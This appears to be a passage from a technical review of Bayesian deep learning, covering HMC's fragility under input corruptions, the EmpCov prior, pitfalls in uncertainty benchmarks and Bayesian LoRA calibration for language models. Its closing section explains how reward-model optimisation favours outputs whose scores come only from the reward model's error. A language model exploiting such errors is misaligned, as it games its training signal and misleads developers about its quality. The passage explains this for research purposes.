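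If an input variable is zero in every training example, and the prior treats its weights as independent of the others, those weights provably keep exactly their prior distribution. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the same holds for any combination of input variables that never changes. For example, if two pixels are always equal, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. For convolutional layers, such a pattern must hold in every small patch of the training images.

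The table shows accuracy on MNIST for a network with two fully connected hidden layers.

| Test images | MAP network | Mean-field inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Increased brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The damage depends on the type of corruption. Noise changes images in every direction, including directions in which the training images were constant, whereas shifting an image leaves most patterns within small patches intact. To test this explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise only along selected directions. The MAP and HMC networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most. Noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary least barely affected the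 MAP network but made the HMC network much less accurate.

The proofs concern the exact posterior, so better sampling would not remove the problem, even if poor sampling partly explains why different HMC chains can disagree on corrupted images, as described earlier. Cruder methods are often less affected. Deep ensembles average several MAP networks, each of which has weights near zero in the unused directions. Mean-field inference can't represent a combination of weights that is free to vary while each weight on its own is constrained, so it avoids part of the problem, but not the case where a single pixel is always zero.

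Smaller training sets leave more directions in weight space unconstrained. When trained on 50 MNIST images, the MAP network was 66.4% accurate and HMC was 53.4% accurate. With 1,000 images, their accuracies differed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A loss of accuracy would be less serious if the network's confidence fell by the right amount. In tests with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the HMC network had better average log-likelihood and calibration than the MAP network. Under heavy corruption, though, it was much worse than a deep ensemble on both measures, and it was worse than even the MAP network on pixelated images and images with impulse noise.

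### Priors that ignore unused directions

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that gives first-layer weights little freedom in directions where the training inputs don't vary. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the prior for the weights into each first-layer unit is

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha S + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. They call it EmpCov, for empirical covariance. In a direction with no variation, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$.

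For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. It gave little or no improvement on brighter or foggy images. Those corruptions add roughly the same amount to every pixel, which shifts a filter's output by that amount times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior, SumFilter, keeps this sum close to zero, and it greatly improved accuracy on both brighter and foggy images. Neither prior solved the problem completely. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, for example, the network with EmpCov was still less accurate than the MAP network.

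In the two-variable example, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.0001 brings the average prediction for (1, 5) back to 1, but the standard deviation falls from 3.3 to 0.05. The prior restores accuracy by encoding the assumption that variables which never changed in training don't matter. This is sensible for noise in the corner of an image. But if $x_2$ were a warning light that had never come on during training, the network would be confident when it came on, despite having no evidence about its effect.

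### What this means for partially Bayesian networks

Using a distribution over only the last layer avoids most of the harm. Izmailov and colleagues point out that in regression with fixed features and a Gaussian prior, averaging predictions over the last layer's posterior gives the MAP prediction. An unfamiliar input can therefore increase the uncertainty without moving the average away from the MAP prediction. In classifiers with more than two classes, averaging can still change which class is most probable, but the inputs to the last layer stay the same across posterior samples.

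For the same reason, a Bayesian last layer can respond to a new input direction only if the trained feature map passes it on. If a feature is zero on all the training images but active on an unfamiliar one, the uncertainty rises, as in the earlier two-feature example. But if ordinary training has set the first-layer weights in the new direction to zero, the feature map removes the change before it reaches the last layer. The network then makes the same prediction with the same confidence, which is good if the change was noise but not if it was important.

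Making the first layer Bayesian has the opposite effect. Its weights multiply unused input directions, so with an ordinary Gaussian prior they can add the noise that Izmailov and colleagues describe. The good results described earlier for a Bayesian first hidden layer on molecules don't rule this out, because each test used molecules from a single dataset. Someone who makes the first layer Bayesian should check how accuracy changes when previously constant inputs start to vary, and consider a prior like EmpCov.

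### When all the plausible networks make the same mistake

In online debates about whether Bayesian methods could make AI systems safer, one objection is that the networks in a posterior may all rely on the same spurious correlation. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, networks that recognise grass fit the data as well as networks that recognise cows. If the posterior consists almost entirely of grass detectors, their predictions for a cow on a beach will be wrong in the same way, and averaging them will not reveal the error.

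Whether a Bayesian network stays confident on an unfamiliar input depends on the prior. For example, suppose a linear model has two features, one for the background and one for the animal. In each of 100 training examples, both features are 1 or both are −1, and the label equals their shared value. The noise variance is 1. The test input has a background of 1 and an animal of −1, and the correct answer is −1.

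| Prior variance, background weight | Prior variance, animal weight | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

With equal prior variances, the posterior includes models that rely on either feature, and their predictions disagree, so the standard deviation is large. With a prior that strongly favours the background, nearly all the plausible models rely on it, so the prediction is confidently wrong even though the inference is exact.

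Sceptics are partly right that anyone who knew the right prior could build the same preference into ordinary training. An ordinary model with equal penalties on both weights would also predict 0 here. But it would not show that models with very different predictions fit the data equally well, so the distribution is still useful when the prior leaves both explanations open.

Izmailov and colleagues ran a related experiment on MNIST. In the training images, ten added pixels revealed the correct digit, but the test images lacked these pixels. With fully connected networks, the MAP network and an ensemble of ten both reached 88.7% accuracy, so the ensemble's members seem to have made largely the same mistakes. HMC reached 90.8%, but its log-likelihood was worse. With convolutional networks, accuracy was 48.6% for the MAP network, 64.3% for HMC and 73.0% for the ensemble. These networks relied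 much more on the added pixels, but they differed enough for averaging to help.

EmpCov did not help in this experiment, and with fully connected networks it lowered accuracy to 87.0%. The added pixels vary a lot across the training images, so the prior gives their weights a larger variance. EmpCov protects against directions that are absent from the training data, but these spurious pixels appear in every training image.

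A network that is Bayesian only in its last layer can also fail because of its feature map. If the feature map represents the grass but not the cow, no setting of the last layer's weights can rely on the cow, however broad the prior over those weights.

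## Do the usual tests measure the uncertainty they claim to measure?

The usual tests only partly measure the uncertainty they claim to measure. Researchers can't observe epistemic uncertainty directly, so they judge estimates of it by how well those estimates work for a task, such as detecting OOD images or choosing which examples to label. The ideal uncertainty score differs between tasks, and a method can rank second on one task and last on another. Unequal tuning, too few training runs and other faults in a comparison can also change the rankings.

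### Four tasks, four ideal scores

Paplhám and colleagues worked out which score would perform best on each task if one knew the true distribution of the data.

The best score for OOD detection is the density ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which compares how common an input is in the OOD source and in the training source. No other score detects more OOD inputs at the same false alarm rate. The ratio does not depend on the network's predictions or its errors.

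An input can also be rare in the training data without having a high ratio. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Among familiar inputs, −3 is rarer than 2, so a detector based on rarity would flag −3 first. But the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and only 0.0003 at −3, because −3 is even rarer among OOD inputs.

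In active learning, the ideal score for choosing a single input to label is the expected error reduction, which is how much the model's average error over all test inputs would fall after labelling that input and retraining. In selective prediction, the model declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs, and the ideal score is the total risk, which is the expected error on an input from any cause. The ideal score for epistemic uncertainty is the regret, which is the avoidable part of the total risk and is what mutual information estimates.

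Suppose a model classifies handwritten digits as 1s or 7s. Smudged digits are equally likely to be either, and the model was trained on one of each. Clear digits are always 1s, and the model was trained on two in a common style and one in a rare style. For each of these three kinds of digit, the model counts the training labels, adds one to the count for each class and predicts the resulting proportions. The training source contains 45% smudged digits, 50% clear digits in the common style and 5% clear digits in the rare style. For the OOD source, the shares are 45%, 25% and 30%. The last three columns use log loss, in nats.

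| Kind of digit | Predicted chance of a 1 | Density ratio | Expected error reduction | Total risk | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged | 50% | 1.0 | −0.009 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Clear, common style | 75% | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Clear, rare style | 67% | 6.0 | 0.006 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

Total risk ranks the smudged digits first, although nobody could predict them better than the model does, and regret ranks them last. Expected error reduction reverses the order given by total risk. It favours the common style because a label there improves half of all predictions, while another label for a smudged digit would worsen a correct 50/50 prediction by moving it to 60/40. The density ratio gives a fourth order, which would change with the OOD source even if the model stayed the same.

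### Rankings on images with repeated labels

Calculating regret requires the true probability of each label, which ordinary datasets do not contain. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used CIFAR-10H, for which about fifty people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and treated each label's share of the votes as its true probability.

Their main measure is the normalised regret area. They remove images one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and calculate the average regret of the remaining images at each step. They then average these values over all steps. The normalised result is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one. The normalised risk area does the same with total risk. The table shows five of the fourteen methods, with results averaged over three seeds (training runs with different random starts) and each method's rank in brackets. All scores are for epistemic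 estimates. The active-learning column gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, averaged over nine rounds of labelling.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, less similar images | Accuracy, active learning | Risk area, log loss | Regret area, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 87.2% (4) | 90.7% (3) | 77.5% (8) | 0.506 (8) | 0.476 (7) |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 90.2% (1) | 92.9% (2) | 83.1% (1) | 0.495 (7) | 0.478 (8) |
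| Dropout before the last layer, 10% | 83.4% (8) | 87.4% (8) | 78.6% (5) | 0.573 (10) | 0.540 (10) |
| Dropout, 50% | 83.7% (7) | 89.3% (5) | 77.7% (6) | 0.591 (11) | 0.557 (12) |
| Mean-field variational network | 83.1% (9) | 81.6% (13) | 62.3% (14) | 0.380 (3) | 0.375 (4) |

Across all fourteen methods, the regret ranking had little relation to the OOD rankings. The rank correlation was 0.18 for CIFAR-100 and 0.04 for the less similar images, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For example, the ensemble was first or second at OOD detection and active learning but eighth by regret, and the variational network was last at active learning but fourth by regret. Chance differences between runs do not explain the mismatch, because the regret rankings from two seeds correlated at 0.93.

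On CIFAR-10H, selective prediction gave nearly the same ranking as regret, with a correlation of 0.96. Regret makes up about 69% of the total risk on that dataset, so the two scores put the images in much the same order. On Treeversity#6, a set of tree images, regret was only 23% of the risk for networks trained on the vote shares, and the correlation between the rankings fell to 0.25.

Paplhám and colleagues also tested fifteen methods on eight image datasets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research. The variational network ranked second by mean regret area (0.511) but last by mean AUROC for OOD detection (50.0%, which is chance). Last-layer Laplace ranked fifth by regret area (0.523) and second by AUROC (84.3%). It dropped to 13th by regret area but stayed second by AUROC when the networks trained on only the majority label for each image.

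The order was different again on APPA-REAL, where people guessed the ages of faces. Dropout at 50% ranked 2nd of 14 by regret area under absolute error, the variational network 3rd, the deep ensemble 11th and last-layer Laplace 12th. All the methods there trained only a small network on top of the same frozen feature map. The ensemble's main advantage elsewhere is probably that its members learn different features, which they could not do here.

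In active learning on CIFAR-10, using last-layer Laplace to choose which images to label gave an average accuracy of 77.5%, while choosing them at random gave 77.6%. A better estimate of regret might not have helped. When Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose examples on seven of the other datasets, an ordinary score from the same network, such as entropy, did better in 79 of 81 comparisons.

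The regret results have limits too, because regret under log loss is sensitive to stray votes. With fifty votes on a picture of a cat, one stray vote for "dog" counts as a 2% chance of a dog. If a network gave "dog" a probability of 0.001%, its regret on that image would be 0.13 nats under log loss but only 0.0008 under Brier loss, which adds up squared differences between probabilities. Such votes may be one reason the regret rankings under the two losses had a correlation of only 0.42.

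More importantly for OOD inputs, regret was measured only on familiar images. The low correlations show that OOD detection is a poor guide to regret on those images, but not which method's uncertainty best matches its regret on unfamiliar ones. Repeated labels for corrupted images would make it possible to test this. For images of unknown classes, no correct label is available, so regret has no clear meaning.

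### Uncertainty about the label is a different matter

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual OOD detectors measure the wrong thing. A network's confidence reflects its certainty about which known label to assign, whereas OOD detection requires knowing whether the input came from another source. A network can be confident about an OOD input or uncertain about an in-distribution one.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Networks are uncertain about these photographs, even though the photographs come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues tried to separate such photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Networks were also as confident on a set of striped textures as on familiar images, so detection of the textures was close to chance. Across 14 image models, a confidence threshold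 that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average.

Li and colleagues extend their argument to epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited training data, the posterior shrinks to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but OOD inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they applied last-layer Laplace to a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the level of the MAP network.

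That experiment used the confidence of the averaged prediction. Ranking inputs by their epistemic variance might not get worse in the same way. In a Bayesian linear regression on fixed features, the epistemic variance after many examples is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\phi(x)^\top C^{-1}\phi(x),$$

where $C$ is the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ over the training examples. Doubling the data halves the variance of every input, so the order stays the same. And if the training features never vary in some direction, the variance in that direction does not shrink at all, as in the earlier two-feature example. More data therefore brings confidence back to that of the MAP network, but it need not remove the information in the variance. The objection about overlapping features still applies.

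Li and colleagues also note that detecting a shift can conflict with classifying the shifted inputs correctly. If a network stays confident on blurred photographs because it classifies them correctly, that confidence counts as a failure on an OOD test. In their experiment, outlier exposure improved detection of unknown classes on most test sets but reduced accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than ten percentage points.

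### Are the two kinds of uncertainty separate in practice?

If aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things, some images should score high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) checked this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* for twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including last-layer Laplace, deep ensembles and dropout. They split the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts in the usual way. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

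Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are less common in the ImageNet training data, so models learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that dividing the entropy fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The mathematics suggests one reason. For two classes, if the logit has a small variance $v$ and the predicted probability is $p$, the mutual information is approximately

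$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,p(1-p).$$

Like entropy, $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so the two parts rise and fall together unless $v$ differs a lot between inputs. The formula gives 0.0125 nats for an ambiguous familiar image with $p = 0.5$ and $v = 0.1$, but only 0.0025 nats for an unfamiliar image with $p = 0.99$ and $v = 0.5$.

In 2026, Paplhám and colleagues replied that a high correlation between the estimates may be accurate, because the true quantities can be correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, where networks make most of their errors on ambiguous images, true aleatoric uncertainty and regret had a rank correlation of 0.87. This does not contradict the 0.45 that Mucsányi and colleagues reported for ImageNet using a different estimation method. On the eight other datasets, the true correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.62 for networks trained on the vote shares.

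The reply does not show that current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty well. Paplhám and colleagues proved that the best way to limit both risk and regret is to reject inputs according to a weighted sum of the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret. A method with two good estimates should therefore gain by combining them. On the two datasets where the true quantities differed most clearly, the typical method's best combination came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than its best single estimate. The correlation alone is not enough to judge a method, but the second estimate has added little so far.

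### How faults in a comparison can reverse a ranking

Even a suitable task can give a misleading result if one method was tuned better than the others. Last-layer Laplace, for example, was tuned using noise before the scaled-noise tests described earlier. Mucsányi and colleagues found that a detector based on Mahalanobis distance was the best at recognising corrupted ImageNet images, but it was the only method whose training had included those corruptions, at the same strength as in the test. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of corruption.

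A single setting can decide which method wins. On APPA-REAL, the variational network had a regret area of 0.526. Dropout had 0.486 at a rate of 50% and 0.567 at 10%, so it would rank first in a study that used only the higher rate but second in one that used only the lower rate. Readers can spot this problem by checking which data each method's settings were chosen on and whether the winner keeps its lead on another kind of unfamiliar input.

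Differences in accuracy can look like differences in the quality of uncertainty estimates. A common score for selective prediction is the average accuracy on the remaining inputs as the model rejects more of them. A network with 96% accuracy that rejects inputs at random scores 0.96, while one with 70% accuracy that rejects all its errors first scores only 0.95, even though that is the best possible order. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, evidential networks and posterior networks were the best at telling correct predictions from errors, but they lost this advantage on selective prediction because they were less accurate.

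The same problem affects the comparison between ensembles and variational networks on CIFAR-10H. Without normalisation, the ensemble had the better regret area, 0.136 against 0.175. After normalisation, the variational network was ahead, 0.375 against 0.478. The ensemble classified 95.9% of the images correctly and the variational network 89.1%, so the ensemble had less regret to begin with, but its uncertainty was worse at identifying where that regret was. Someone choosing a system may care more about the unnormalised result, but only the normalised one measures the quality of the uncertainty.

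Active learning has a similar flaw as a test of uncertainty, because an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network whichever images are labeled. The ensemble's 83.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that it chose better images to label. On APPA-REAL, each method also had a run in which the images were chosen at random. Compared with those runs, choosing images by epistemic uncertainty reduced the average error from 6.32 to 6.09 years for the ensemble and from 6.29 to 6.14 years for last-layer Laplace, so the ensemble gained slightly more.

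A third fault is to use total uncertainty to support a claim about epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg separate the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises them, since most methods can be paired with most measures. The choice of measure matters a lot when error is defined only as whether the predicted class is wrong. The table gives normalised regret areas on CIFAR-10H for this kind of error.

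| Method | Epistemic estimate | Total estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.969 | 0.103 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.347 | 0.066 |
| Mean-field variational network | 0.184 | 0.121 |

The variational network is the best of the three with the epistemic estimate and the worst with the total estimate. Last-layer Laplace is almost as bad as a random order with the epistemic estimate. For this kind of error, that estimate is exactly zero whenever every sampled network picks the same class, so last-layer Laplace probably gave most images a score of zero and could not rank them. A paper may not measure the uncertainty it claims to measure if it calls its method epistemic but reports the entropy or confidence of the averaged prediction.

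A few pairs of datasets cannot represent all unfamiliar inputs, and the ranking of methods can change from one pair to another. In Paplhám and colleagues' tests, last-layer Laplace had an AUROC of 91.2% with networks trained on the Pig dataset, and the deep ensemble had 55.1%. With networks trained on Treeversity#6, the ensemble had 96.3% and last-layer Laplace had 80.2%. In both cases the unfamiliar images came from other datasets in the same collection. DDU, which measures density in feature space, was the best of fourteen methods on the less similar images with CIFAR-10 (93.5%) and the worst on APPA-REAL (22.3%). Mucsányi and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet gave substantially different rankings on nine of thirteen tasks.

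An easy test may also measure where the images came from rather than whether their content is unfamiliar. For APPA-REAL, Paplhám and colleagues collected drawings, dolls and animals that a face detector had mistaken for human faces. A simple classifier trained on the network's features separated these images from the familiar faces with an AUROC of 98.3%. But it also separated ordinary photographs of human faces in the same web collection from the familiar faces, with an AUROC of 93.6%. Much of the difference therefore came from the source of the pictures.

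Finally, a small difference may depend on the random seed. On CIFAR-10H, last-layer Laplace had a regret area of 0.476 (standard deviation 0.033 across seeds) and the ensemble had 0.478 (standard deviation 0.012). If the results vary independently and roughly normally, comparing one run of each would put the ensemble ahead about 48% of the time. A single pair of runs would reverse the variational network's much larger lead over the ensemble only about 3% of the time. Whole rankings can also be unstable. On QualityMRI, one of the smallest datasets, the regret rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.02.

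### What to demand from a comparison

Before believing that one method beats another, a reader should expect at least the following:

- The study names the decision that the uncertainty should support and the kind of unfamiliar input, and it uses a measure that fits both.
- The settings of every method come from the same kind of validation data, with similar effort. If one method needs OOD examples, the others should have them too, and the test should include OOD inputs of a different kind.
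- Accuracy appears next to every uncertainty result. The comparison includes the confidence of a single ordinary network, and in active learning each method also has a run with random labels.
- All methods use the same measure, either total or epistemic. Reporting both is better.
- The tests cover several training datasets and several kinds of unfamiliar input, including ones that resemble the training data.
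- Each method has at least three independent training runs, preferably five, and its lead is clearly larger than the variation between them.

Few studies meet all of these conditions. Mucsányi and colleagues searched for good settings for every method and ran five seeds, which took 1.5 years of processor time, but one method's training included the test corruptions. Paplhám and colleagues trained 1,050 networks, but they used one architecture per dataset and did not tune the dropout rates. Their results are good evidence that a five-member ensemble (AUROC 90.2%) distinguishes CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 images better than last-layer Laplace (87.2%), with standard deviations of at most 0.2 percentage points. These results do not show that either method is better at identifying regret on CIFAR-10.

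## Does the approach work for language models and reward models?

Putting a distribution over a small part of a language model's weights makes the model much less overconfident on short multiple-choice questions, mainly when there is little training data. But dividing the logits by a single constant often works about as well. For reward models, which score a language model's outputs, there is some evidence that penalizing uncertainty makes the scores harder to exploit, but that evidence comes from very small models.

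### A head or an adapter

A pretrained language model has billions of weights, far too many to sample in practice. One option is to freeze them all and add an ordinary Bayesian last layer, or head, which outputs class logits or a single score.

The other option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$h = W_0 a + B A a$$

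Here $a$ is the layer's input, $h$ is its output, and the rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. A Bayesian adapter has a distribution over $A$, $B$ or both.

Adapters usually sit in every attention layer, so a network with Bayesian adapters has few Bayesian weights, but they are spread across many layers. Different samples of the adapter can produce different features for the same text, whereas a Bayesian head receives the same features every time. However, most methods need a pass through the whole model for every sample.

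### Laplace-LoRA

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to adapters. They chose fine-tuning because pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, while fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to make them overconfident. They first fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, then has five steps:

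1. Treat $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers and estimate the curvature of the loss for each, in Kronecker-factored form.
2. Compress the larger factor. One factor is only 8 by 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as big as the matrix that LoRA avoids training. The method builds a low-rank version without ever storing the full one.
3. Choose the prior precision by marginal likelihood.
4. Linearise the model in the adapter weights. The logits of the possible answers then have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $J \Sigma J^\top$, where $J$ contains the logits' derivatives with respect to the adapter weights and $\Sigma$ is the weights' covariance.
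5. Sample logits and average the probabilities, as in last-layer Laplace.

The table shows NLL after 5,000 training steps. Winogrande asks which of two names fits a blank in a sentence, and OpenBookQA asks school science questions. The last two columns use exam questions to test the model trained on OpenBookQA. The bottom row, added here for comparison, is the NLL from giving every option the same probability.

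| Method | Winogrande, small | OpenBookQA | Computer science | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 3.15 | 0.99 | 1.90 | 2.12 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 2.81 | 0.95 | 1.86 | 2.09 |
| Ensemble of 3 adapters | 2.46 | 0.87 | 1.74 | 2.04 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.74 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

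Laplace-LoRA was the best method in every column, with about the same accuracy as the others. But the ordinary adapter was an easy baseline to beat. On the small Winogrande set, it trained for 5,000 steps of four examples each, or about 31 passes over the 640 examples, and its NLL was far worse than it would have been if it had given each answer 50%. Laplace-LoRA's NLL of 0.60 is also only slightly better than the 0.63 that a model with the same 67% accuracy would get by stating 67% confidence every time. Most of the gain therefore came from lowering confidence overall, not from telling easy questions from hard ones.

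On the law questions, Laplace-LoRA reduced the calibration error from 35% to 25%, but its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was still worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. It was less overconfident on unfamiliar questions than the other methods, but still badly overconfident.

Yang and colleagues also ran a version with a fifth of the training data held back for validation. Temperature scaling then came within 0.01 to 0.05 of Laplace-LoRA's NLL on all six datasets and had a lower calibration error on one.

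On a medium-sized version of Winogrande, choosing the prior variance on validation data instead of by marginal likelihood also nearly closed the gap between the output-layer and all-adapter versions. With marginal likelihood, the output-layer version had an NLL of 1.45, compared with 0.63 for all adapters. With validation data, the NLLs were 0.56 and 0.55, although the ordinary adapter that both started from was worse in this second comparison. The output layer's poor results in the table may therefore reflect a badly chosen prior variance more than the lack of uncertainty in the earlier layers.

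### Adapters that are simpler to fit

*BLoB* (2024) learns the distribution during fine-tuning, with a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and rank 8, that means 32,768 variances. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) reduced this to eight by putting a random vector $s$ between the two matrices, so that the update becomes $B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$. Their method, ScalaBL, adds only about 1,000 parameters to the whole model, which let them use a base model four times larger than in earlier work.

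Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to an already trained adapter (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*). It first rewrites $B$ so that its columns are perpendicular, with lengths $d_1, \dots, d_r$, and adjusts $A$ to keep the product $BA$ the same. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/d_i$ to row $i$ of $A$. For example, if the lengths are 2 and 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, the noise in the two rows has standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.02, and multiplying by $B$ changes both to 0.01. A search then finds the largest $\sigma$ that changes the NLL on training examples by no more than 0.3%.

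The noise in the product therefore doesn't depend on how the adapter's scale is divided between $A$ and $B$, which avoids the scaling problem that Pal and Rai found in ReLU networks.

Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on OpenBookQA and tested it on college chemistry questions. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 1.91 for both the ordinary adapter and dropout, 1.40 for an ensemble, 1.39 for TFB, 1.34 for BLoB and 1.27 for Laplace-LoRA. Giving every answer equal probability would score 1.39, so even the best method was only slightly better than that. On OpenBookQA, Laplace-LoRA scored 0.94, worse than the ordinary adapter's 0.61, while BLoB scored 0.34. Laplace-LoRA probably did well on chemistry because it was underconfident in general.

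They also applied TFB's noise to the last layer alone, after training on six question sets combined. With 10 samples, the calibration error was 1.14%, compared with 1.05% for noise in all adapters and 4.74% for the ordinary adapter. The last-layer version took 182 seconds, while noise in all adapters took 1,114. With 100 samples, the last-layer version's error fell to 0.92%, and it still took less time than noise in all adapters with 10 samples. All the test questions came from the same sources as the training data, so these results don't show that the last layer is enough on unfamiliar questions.

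### A broader comparison in 2026

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The same research group developed ScalaBL, so it had a stake in the outcome. Methods that need several samples or ensemble members used ten. The first three columns of the table give NLL for the 8-billion-weight model. The last column is for the smallest model, which was trained on OpenBookQA and then tested on physics questions.

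| Method | Winogrande, 640 examples | Winogrande, 10,234 examples | OpenBookQA | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 2.61 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.98 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.41 |
| Dropout | 2.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.94 |
| Ensemble | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.79 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| TFB | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 1.64 |
| BLoB | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 1.38 |
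| ScalaBL | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1.42 |

With 640 examples, three of the four Bayesian adapters cut the NLL by about three quarters, while dropout barely helped. With 10,234 examples, the choice of method hardly mattered. Even in the first column, where the ordinary adapter was right 76% of the time, none of the methods did as well as a simple baseline. A model with that accuracy would get an NLL of 0.55 by always assigning 76% probability to its answer, which is better than any of them scored.

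Temperature scaling had an unfair advantage on Winogrande because it used a validation set of 30,164 labelled questions, and someone with that many labels would train on them. But on OpenBookQA it did as well as BLoB with a validation set of only 500 questions. With the constant chosen on OpenBookQA, it also came close to BLoB and ScalaBL on physics.

Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set. They report that samples from Bayesian adapters often do better than ensembles and need less training. One exception is the largest model on OpenBookQA, where the ensemble had the lowest NLL, at 0.131 against 0.134 for ScalaBL.

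Researchers added increasing noise to medical images and asked yes-or-no questions about them. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters remained confident in their wrong answers. The Bayesian adapters were much less confident, but temperature scaling also made confidence much lower.

The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in active learning. Each model started with 10 labelled examples from a task of matching graphs to equations, then chose 10 more in each round. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better NLL than the ordinary adapter, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that ScalaBL's small number of random parameters prevents overfitting when there are few examples. If so, its lead is only weak evidence that it chose better examples to label.

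Memory use may limit Laplace-LoRA in larger models. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found that fitting the distribution added only 1% to 5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning. But in the 2026 benchmark, Laplace-LoRA's memory use during prediction grew much faster with model size than any other method's.

Other 2026 papers on adapters also report gains. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 7 to 30 billion weights and reduced calibration error by up to 84%, using about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off some of the adapter's $r$ components, much as dropout switches off units, and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) makes the noise depend on the input.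 On predictions of an electronic property of porous materials, its uncertainty estimates followed the actual errors more closely than those of an ensemble of adapters.

### Why optimising a reward pushes outputs off the data

A reward model gives a score $r$ to an answer. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, using the formula

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

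Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning, or to pick the highest-scoring of $n$ answers (best-of-$n$ sampling). Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates.

Suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally good and deserve a score of 0. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 99% of answers that resemble the training data, and 3 on the other 1%, which are strange. A sample of 10 answers usually contains no strange ones. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100, and if the errors are Gaussian, the highest score among the strange answers is 7.5 on average, compared with 1.9 among the ordinary ones. The highest-scoring answer is therefore almost always a strange one, and its score comes entirely from the reward model's error.

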